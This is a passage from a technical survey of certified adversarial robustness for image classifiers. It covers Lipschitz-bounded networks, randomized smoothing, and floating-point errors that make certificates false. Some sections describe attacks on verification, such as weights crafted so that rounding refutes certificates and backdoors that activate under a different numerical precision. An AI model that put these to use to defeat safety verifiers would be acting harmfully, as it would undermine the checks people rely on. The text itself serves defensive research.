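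Other activations avoid this. MinMax sorts its inputs in pairs, so it keeps every value. Given x/√2 and −x/√2, it returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and an output layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 combines them into |x|. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Residual layers such as SLL also work, as in the earlier example where one computed −|x|.

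Brau and colleagues cite proofs that networks with sorting activations, and residual networks with ReLUs, can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1 as closely as desired. The sorting result uses L∞ geometry and may not carry over directly to L2. It is not known whether such approximation is possible for networks with several outputs, which include most classifiers. The theorems also don't establish how large the network must be or whether training will find it. The drop in accuracy probably comes at least partly from training, since results improved so much with larger networks, more data and better loss functions, but it is unclear how much of the drop will remain.

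A transformer's attention layers multiply their inputs by one another, so their slope can grow without limit as the inputs grow. Researchers have built Lipschitz versions by replacing the products with, for example, negative squared distances, but according to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Perceptual distances with 1-Lipschitz features

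The same layers can also handle learned perceptual distances, which were difficult for the exact methods. Suppose a feature network φ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and define the distance between two images x and y as ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖. An attacker who moves x by at most ρ in pixel space can then change its distance to any other image by at most ρ. LPIPS has no such guarantee because it divides feature vectors by their length, which can magnify a tiny change to a very short vector.

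If a classifier uses only these features and the part after φ has Lipschitz constant L, the radius m/(√2·L) holds for the feature distance itself. The certificate then covers every image whose features are that close, including images far away in pixel space. It also covers the ordinary L2 ball of the same radius, because the feature distance never exceeds the pixel distance. Whether people would see the images outside that ball as similar depends on how well φ matches human perception, which the Lipschitz bound does not measure.

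## Randomized smoothing: certifying a noisy vote instead of the network

Building a network from layers that cannot stretch distances restricts its architecture and lowers its accuracy. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, even one whose weights are secret, because it replaces the classifier with a vote. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, and it holds with high probability, not with certainty.

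### The construction

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f. To classify an input x, they make many copies of it, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, and run f on all the copies. The smoothed classifier g returns the most frequent answer. In the ideal version there are infinitely many copies, so g(x) is the class c with the largest probability

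P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is Gaussian noise

Suppose f returns the top class with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half. Then g gives the same answer at every input closer to x than

σΦ⁻¹(p)

in L2 distance. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and a probability of 0.99 gives 1.16.

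The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. A noise vector has a length of about σ√n, which is 194 for σ = 0.5 and a 224 × 224 × 3 ImageNet image (n = 150,528). But the protection depends only on the noise along the direction of the attack, which has a standard deviation of σ. Moving the image by much less than σ can change the vote only slightly, while moving it by 2σ can cut a class's share from 90% to 24%.

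### Why a half-space is the worst case

The proof assumes nothing about f except the value of p. For a fixed attack δ, the worst case is the base classifier with this value of p that would lose the most votes when the centre of the noise moves from x to x + δ.

1. Take any noisy copy z. The density of the noise at z around x + δ, divided by the density at z around x, is exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)). This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ.
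2. Let A be the set of points where f returns the top class. Among all sets with probability p around x, the worst one has the least probability around x + δ. It consists of the points with the lowest ratios, because exchanging any of them for points with higher ratios would raise the probability around x + δ. Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.
3. The points with the lowest ratios form a half-space, δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p).
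4. Moving the centre by δ brings it closer to the flat edge of this half-space by ‖δ‖. The probability of the half-space drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Only the Euclidean length of δ appears in the result, because Gaussian noise with the same σ in every coordinate has the same distribution in every direction. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for any δ longer than the bound, some base classifier with the same p changes its vote. So if we know only p about f, the attacks we can rule out form exactly an L2 ball.

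The bound is exact if f is linear. The decision boundary is then a flat surface at some distance d from the input, so p equals Φ(d/σ) and the formula returns d for every σ.

With more than two classes, an upper bound q on the runner-up's probability gives the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). This can certify an input even when no class has a majority. For example, p = 0.45 and q = 0.1 give 0.58σ. Most implementations set q = 1 − p, which gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) again.

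Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Smoothing therefore gives any classifier a Lipschitz bound without restricting its layers.

### The worked network under noise

Let f return the correct class when 1 − |x1| − |x2| is positive, and let x be the origin. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the diamond a square with sides 1/√2 from the centre. The two rotated noise coordinates are independent, so the probability that a noisy copy stays inside is

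p = (2Φ(1/(√2σ)) − 1)²

For σ = 0.25 this is 0.991, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.35 = 0.59.

The certified radius of 0.59 applies to the smoothed classifier g and does not estimate the exact L2 radius of the original network f, which is 0.707. At (0.9, 0), f is still correct, but g is wrong because only 37% of the noisy copies fall inside the diamond. g can also be robust where f is not. Suppose f misclassified a small disc of radius 0.01 around (0.1, 0). It would then have an adversarial example at a distance of 0.09, but the disc would change so few votes that g would still have a certified radius of 0.58. A smoothing certificate is therefore useful only if the smoothed classifier is the one deployed.

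For this network one can also compute how far the vote itself is robust:

| σ | p | Certified radius from the exact p | Certified radius from 100,000 samples | True radius of the smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.688 | 0.381 | 0.707 |
| 0.2 | 0.9992 | 0.630 | 0.611 | 0.707 |
| 0.25 | 0.991 | 0.588 | 0.579 | 0.706 |
| 0.5 | 0.710 | 0.277 | 0.270 | 0.583 |

The certified radius is smaller than the true radius because it must hold even if all the lost votes lie on one side of x. In this network, they are spread over the four sides of the diamond. Estimating the vote from samples reduces the certified radius further, by far the most for σ = 0.1.

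### Counting votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent answer as the candidate class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many give the candidate class. The copies have to be new, because a class that won the first round may have won partly by luck.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p from this count. The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which exceeds the true p with a probability of at most α, usually 0.1%.
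4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

Even when all n copies agree, the bound is only α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With α = 0.1%, this cap is 2.46σ for 1,000 samples, 3.20σ for 10,000, 3.81σ for 100,000 and 4.35σ for a million. Each tenfold increase in samples adds roughly half a σ. The cap is why σ = 0.1 does so badly in the table, although every sampled vote is correct. Certifying a large radius therefore requires a large σ, which makes the images harder to classify.

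Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance takes many more samples. The second point seems overstated. With 100,000 samples, reducing the chance from 0.1% to 0.0001% lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the number of samples restores it. The stronger objection is that the deployed classifier has to sample too. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per ImageNet prediction, which took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still push the vote close to a tie and make the classifier abstain much more often.

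The confidence bound is valid only if every noisy copy is counted. Some systems discard copies on which the network is unsure and compute p from the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual formula can then certify a ball that contains a decision boundary. In their example, the input is a single number and σ = 1. The filter keeps noisy copies below −1, which get label 0, and above 1, which get label 1. At x = −0.1, label 0 wins 57.6% of the remaining votes, which gives a claimed radius of 0.19. But the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The proof fails because the share of discarded copies also changes as x moves. Dividing by the total number of copies gives the correct radius of 0.1. The formula remains valid for the remaining votes if the filter's accepted region is convex. Khilji and colleagues also found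 label changes inside the claimed radii of a published confidence filter.

### From 49% to 74% on ImageNet

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a verified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 on full-size ImageNet images, where no other certificate had worked. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. They had to train the base classifier on noisy images, because ordinary classifiers fail on them. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) found that smoothing with σ = 0.5 classified 56.5% of ImageNet images correctly with noise training and 0.4% without it.

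Adding a denoiser allows smoothing to use an ordinary classifier. The system adds the noise, the denoiser removes as much of it as it can, and the classifier labels the result. The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. This is an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. It works on images of the form √α·x + √(1 − α)·noise, where α depends on the step. They therefore choose the step at which (1 − α)/α = σ², multiply the noisy image by √α, and run the denoiser once.

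Running the denoiser once worked better than the usual gradual process, which adds fresh noise at every step and tends to introduce false details. With heavy noise, even a single pass can produce features of the wrong class, and Carlini and colleagues suspect this is why their results worsen at large radii.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fine-tuning the classifier. For each training image, the method searches for noise that makes the denoised image as misleading as possible, then trains the classifier on that denoised image.

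| ImageNet classifier | Images tested | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best earlier result at each radius, as of 2022 | Varies | 57% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser, no fine-tuning, 2022 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned on random noise | 100 | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
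| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned on misleading noise, 2025 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Carlini and colleagues say that their method beats all earlier ones up to a radius of 2, but in their own results it is slightly behind at 1.5 and 2. The last two rows come from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who used a classifier less than a third the size of Carlini's. With only 100 test images, each percentage has a standard error of four to five points, so their claim to the best results so far needs a larger test. Randomized smoothing still has a large advantage over deterministic Lipschitz certificates, the best of which in the previous section verified 22.4% at a radius of 1. Part of that advantage comes from models pretrained on far more data.

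The denoisers make each vote slower. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, and report 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 GPU in batches of 32. Certifying one image with 10,000 samples takes about eight minutes if that is the time for a whole batch, or about four hours if it is the time for each noisy copy. DensePure, which denoises in several steps and takes several votes per copy, needs up to 52 minutes per image. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one network to label noisy images directly, using pairs of images with neighbouring noise levels. It reports 5.3 points more verified accuracy than Carlini and colleagues on average over the radii, with computation reduced by a factor of 85.

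### Fewer samples, or a weaker guarantee

Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Cohen's settings would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). Confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however early one stops sampling, can reduce this time without weakening the guarantee, because easy images need fewer votes. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, a method based on confidence sequences took 25 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 124, with almost the same verified accuracy.

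Other proposals change what the certificate guarantees. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares and calibrates its radii on a separate set of images. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes substitutes that take less computation, with marginal guarantees. A marginal guarantee holds on average over inputs, so certificates can fail more often on some kinds of input than on others.

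Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, is harder to accept. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around x, fits a simple distribution to the resulting class probabilities, and samples from that distribution. Their theorem bounds the error of the fit but not of the linear approximation, and their CIFAR-10 results suggest that the approximation error is large. For networks trained without noise, the actual vote under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 is correct for only 8.4% of images, yet they report certifying 75.2% at a radius of 1.0, also without noise training. These radii therefore cannot be valid for the Gaussian vote, and Cohen's proof does not cover them.

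### L∞ distance in high dimension

Dividing by √n to turn an L2 certificate into an L∞ one shrinks the radius more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, since √n is 388 for an ImageNet image. Even an L2 radius of 3 becomes an L∞ radius of less than 2/255. A common L∞ target of 8/255 would need an L2 radius of 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 samples would require σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the whole range from black to white.

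Changing the type of noise would not solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise that guarantees an L∞ radius of ρ for every base classifier must have a standard deviation of order √n·ρ in almost every pixel. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that no method based only on the top class's probability can certify a useful share of inputs at L∞ radii of order 1/√n or more. Gaussian noise already achieves the best possible dependence on n, up to a constant factor, as *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) also finds.

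These limits are less severe for images than they look, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image and divides the noise's standard deviation by four, so a classifier can tolerate about four times as much noise at the higher resolution. This cancels the fourfold increase in √n. Raising the resolution alone therefore leaves the L∞ radius about the same, though it is already small.

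The impossibility results also do not rule out methods that measure more than one probability, such as double sampling, which takes a second vote under a different noise distribution. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), double sampling can certify L2 radii that grow like √n, which would keep the L∞ radius constant. This cannot hold for every classifier, because a linear classifier's boundary may be close to x in any dimension.

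### Ellipsoids, Wasserstein distance and other sets

Ellipsoids need only a change of coordinates. If the noise has covariance matrix S, rescaling the input turns it into standard noise, and the certificate covers every δ with

δᵀS⁻¹δ < Φ⁻¹(p)²

Using more noise in some directions therefore gives a longer radius there. The largest L2 ball inside this ellipsoid depends on the direction with the least noise, and these methods can be compared with ordinary L2 results only by using that ball's radius.

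For Wasserstein distance, one can add the noise to the flow between neighbouring pixels, so that intensity leaving one pixel arrives in its neighbour. If moving one unit of intensity to an adjacent pixel counts as 1, the distance is the smallest total flow that turns one image into the other. An attack of size ρ shifts the flow vector by at most ρ in L1 distance, and so by at most ρ in L2 distance. Gaussian noise on the flows therefore certifies a Wasserstein radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). The noisy images can contain negative pixel values, which the base classifier must handle.

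Adding noise to a generator's latent vector works in the same way and certifies an L2 ball in latent space, where a Euclidean ball is best justified. For L1 distance, uniform noise does better than Gaussian noise. Lin and colleagues collect results showing 48.2% verified accuracy on ImageNet at an L1 radius of 1, compared with 34.6% for their Gaussian baseline at an L2 radius of 1, which covers the same L1 ball. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) randomises the training labels instead of the input, so its certificate limits what an attacker can achieve by corrupting those labels.

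## Whether a computed certificate can be trusted

The theorems behind all these methods are about real numbers, but computers work with rounded ones. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits and the 64-bit format about sixteen. A certificate can therefore be false even when the theorem is correct, either because the verifier rounds in the unsafe direction or because the deployed network computes slightly different scores from the ideal network in the theorem. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted the robustness claims of a complete verifier. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong answers.

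L2 certificates are more exposed to numerical error than box certificates. They require square roots, and many also require spectral norms, which programs approximate by iteration. The semidefinite methods also need a solver, which stops near the optimum.

Rounding error in a single square root can make a certified radius too large. The exact radius of the worked network at the origin is 1/√2, or 0.70710678118654752 to 17 digits. In 64-bit arithmetic, dividing 1 by √2 gives a result slightly below this, but taking the square root of 0.5 gives 0.70710678118654757, which is slightly above, so a ball with that radius contains the boundary point (0.5, 0.5). *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) exploits such errors to find adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear classifiers, where the radius formula is exact, and inside a conservative radius from a neural network verifier. Fewer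 attacks succeeded, but some still did, when the true length of the perturbation had to be within the radius as well as its computed length. The paper's remedy is interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper bound for every number and always rounds them outwards.

### A spectral norm that comes out too small

Rounding usually affects only the last digits, but stopping an iteration too early can make even the first digit wrong. Power iteration, the usual way to find the spectral norm of a matrix W, repeatedly multiplies a starting vector v by WᵀW, which turns v towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate is then ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. The spectral norm is the largest value of this ratio, so every estimate is too low until the iteration converges. The certified radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, so a low estimate makes the radius too large.

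For example, let W have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let the margin be

1 − (ReLU(2x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 + 2x2))/√2

The spectral norm of W is 3 and the output weights have length 1, so the certified radius at the origin is 1/3. This radius is exact, so any overestimate of it would make the certificate false. The table compares power iteration, started from the vector (1, −0.9), with Gram iteration.

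| Rounds | Power iteration | Claimed radius | Gram iteration | Claimed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.011 | 0.9891 | 3.162 | 0.3162 |
| 1 | 1.570 | 0.6368 | 3.009 | 0.3323 |
| 2 | 2.930 | 0.3413 | 3.0001 | 0.3333 |
| 3 | 2.999 | 0.3334 | 3.0000 | 0.3333 |

After one round, power iteration gives a radius of 0.637, but the input (0.24, 0.24) is misclassified at a distance of only 0.34. Starting from (1, −1) is worse because W maps this vector to itself, so the estimate stays at 1 however long the iteration runs. A random start makes this very unlikely but not impossible. Small errors also compound over many layers. If the estimates for nine layers are each 1% too low, the radius is about 9% too large.

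Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm of W from above. It replaces W with WᵀW, then repeats the step on the result. Each round squares the stretch factors, so factors of 3 and 1 become 9 and 1, then 81 and 1. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm, and the relative gap between the two shrinks as one factor comes to dominate. Taking one square root of the Frobenius norm per round undoes the squaring and gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of W. In the example, the Frobenius norm of W is √10, or 3.162, and one round lowers the bound to the square root of √82, or 3.009.

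### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, built Gram iteration into a certifier for GloRo networks. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover that checks each procedure against the programmer's statement of what it must achieve. They proved that whenever the certifier accepts an output at a given radius, no input within that L2 distance of the original changes the class. The proof covers the computation of the Lipschitz bounds as well as the final comparison, but it takes some standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, such as the inequality between the two norms above.

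The certifier avoids rounding by computing with exact fractions. Repeated squaring would give these fractions enormous numerators and denominators, so after each round it rescales the matrix, cuts its entries to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the part it cut off. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2. If the first guess is too high, every later guess is at least √x. For √2, a first guess of 2 leads to 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216.

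Tobler and colleagues also found three faults in the original GloRo certifier. Its power iteration added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which made it underestimate the norms of layers with small weights. It also certified, at every radius, any input whose output scores were all equal, although such an input is on the decision boundary. The third fault, and the only one caused by rounding, was that the Lipschitz constant of a network with extremely small weights could become zero. To show how serious the first fault could be, they constructed an MNIST network for which the original certifier reported a verified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the test images it had certified.

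| Network | L2 radius | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Time for the Lipschitz bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 hidden layers | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.4% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST, 12 hidden layers | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.5% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 8 hidden layers | 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.0% | 19 hours |

The program computes the bounds once per network and then needs about 8 milliseconds per image. The old code's verified accuracy on these networks was at most 0.22 points higher, so power iteration seems accurate enough in ordinary use, but nothing in its output shows when it is inaccurate.

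The Dafny certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which partly explains why its CIFAR-10 result is so far below LipNeXt's at the same radius.

### Rounding in the network itself

The Dafny proof still assumes that the network computes its scores in real arithmetic. Rounding in the network can therefore make a certificate false, although Lipschitz bounds are usually loose and the slack may absorb the error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates for all three networks in the table, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the radii in the table, an attack search over ordinary 8-bit images found no counterexamples.

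The result changes if an attacker controls the weights. Murray added very large biases to the last hidden layer and offset them in the output layer. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.03 and then subtracting it gives 0. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant, so the certifier's results stayed nearly the same. The MNIST network's accuracy stayed at 98.33%. But the search refuted the certificates of 24 MNIST, 204 Fashion-MNIST and 370 CIFAR-10 test images. This is mainly a concern for people who download networks from sources they don't trust.

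Using a larger Lipschitz constant does not solve the problem. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical, so the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray instead adds two error terms to the usual condition:

computed margin at x̂ > L·ρ + E_centre + E_ball

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin in real arithmetic. The first error term bounds the rounding error in the margin at x̂, and the second bounds it at every other input in the ball. Both are calculated layer by layer, with each layer multiplying the earlier error by roughly its spectral norm and adding its own rounding error. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the format. For the worked network in 32-bit arithmetic, the two terms come to about 10⁻⁶ near the exact radius, which shortens the certified radius by less than a millionth.

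Accounting for rounding errors reduces verified accuracy by different amounts on different trained networks. It fell from 95.4% to 95.2% on MNIST and from 79.5% to 78.5% on Fashion-MNIST, but from 36.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10. The drop is larger on CIFAR-10 because rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, and CIFAR-10 images are about 200 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for images of handwritten characters. Network size does not explain the drop, since a network with the same architecture lost less than a point on the handwritten characters. Also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the two results differ raises verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 27.5%.

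Bound propagation can lose more of its certificates when rounding is taken into account. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the verifier ERAN proved 41.3% of the images correct and robust over a box that fits inside the L2 ball, assuming real arithmetic. This share fell to 3.0% when Murray accounted for 32-bit rounding, even with some of the errors left out.

Murray also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and bounds its rounding error, which cuts the time for the CIFAR-10 network from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds. The proofs are machine-checked in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program without such a proof. The Python program accounts for the network's rounding, which the verified Dafny program ignores.

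### Turning a solver's answer into a proof

Semidefinite methods depend on a numerical solver that stops near the optimum, so a certificate can be wrong if the solver stops above the true minimum margin. For the worked network with ρ = 0.72, that minimum is −0.018, so the network is not robust. A solver that searches for the worst input might stop at (0.6, 0.39), where the margin is still 0.01, and the network would look robust.

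The dual problem errs in the safe direction. For the worked network, the parabolas from the section on bound propagation give

margin ≥ 1 − c − ρ²/(2c) for every c > 0

With ρ = 0.7, the best choice is c = 0.495. A solver that stops at c = 0.5 still proves a margin of at least 0.01. If it stops at c = 0.4, it gets a lower bound of −0.0125, which is valid but too weak to prove robustness. At ρ = 0.72, no value of c gives a positive bound. A suboptimal λ in SDP-CROWN also gives a valid but weaker bound, although the method's hidden-layer balls still need upper bounds on the spectral norms.

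In general, a dual point gives a valid bound only if it is feasible, meaning that it satisfies the constraints of the dual problem. One constraint usually requires a matrix to be positive semidefinite, which a solver achieves only approximately. Dathathri and colleagues correct for this by lowering the bound according to the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. But estimating that eigenvalue from a trial vector has the same flaw as power iteration. The estimate is never below the true value, so the correction may be too small to make the bound valid.

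Suppose the matrix has rows (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1), and the squares of the two variables sum to at most 4. The smallest eigenvalue is −0.01, so the correction is 0.04. Estimating the eigenvalue with the trial vector (1, −0.9) gives −0.0044, and so a correction of 0.018. A solver bound of 0.03 would then seem to prove robustness, but subtracting the proper correction of 0.04 leaves −0.01. Gershgorin's theorem, which affine-image SDP-CROWN also relies on, gives a safe lower bound on the eigenvalue. In this example that bound is 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, which equals the smallest eigenvalue.

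The last step is to round the final calculation safely. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) combines a rigorous eigenvalue bound with directed rounding, where the program chooses whether to round each result up or down. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026), which is not about neural networks, applies the same idea when a solver's solution slightly violates the dual equations. It rounds the size of the violation up, multiplies it by a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the unknowns, and subtracts the result from the dual value, rounded down. It also subtracts an allowance for rounding in the stored problem data.

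### Wrong answers from leading verifiers

Most leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. A false proof is hard to notice because the right answer is usually unknown. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for false proofs using 26 networks trained to contain 206 counterexamples hidden from attacks. It revealed bugs in all three verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues note that the version in the 2025 competition contains only problems with a counterexample, so a claim of robustness there probably means the verifier has a bug.

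In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, presented at a workshop in July 2026, Tsao and Talbot reported wrong answers on a different benchmark. They chose nine problems and switched off the attacks that many verifiers run first. α,β-CROWN then reported that two networks were safe although other tools found counterexamples, and the GPU version of PyRAT made the same two mistakes. With its competition settings, α,β-CROWN had answered the whole benchmark correctly. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, but they do not rule out ordinary bugs. The CPU version of PyRAT, which rounds safely, ran out of time on both problems, so its results don't show whether rounding was the cause.

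The paper's own solver, JET, stores every value as an interval and rounds outwards. It narrows the intervals by passing constraints forwards and backwards through the network, and splits the set of inputs into smaller boxes when this is not enough. If a box becomes narrower than 10⁻⁶ without an answer, JET returns "unknown". On the nine test problems, JET found two counterexamples and timed out on the other seven. It gave no wrong answers, but this is limited evidence that it is sound, because it never claimed that a network was safe, and only such a claim could have been unsound. JET's definition of the allowed inputs permits any distance, including L2, but the paper names no norm other than L∞ and reports no L2 test.

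Ladner and colleagues report that, as of 2026, the annual competition requires counterexamples to satisfy the input constraints exactly. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, the worked network is robust at ρ = 0.7071, but a tolerance of 0.0001 on the radius would admit the misclassified input (0.50005, 0.50005). A counterexample with an error of up to 10⁻⁴ in the network's output still earns full points, but it cannot prove another tool wrong. An incorrect answer loses 150 points, as many as 15 correct answers earn, but a false proof is penalized only if some tool finds a valid counterexample.

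The organisers run every counterexample in one fixed software environment, since a borderline input may change class in another, but deployed networks have no such protection. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that the result of a calculation depends on its precision and the order of additions. According to Murray, the researchers planted backdoors that activate when the network runs with a different precision or summation order.
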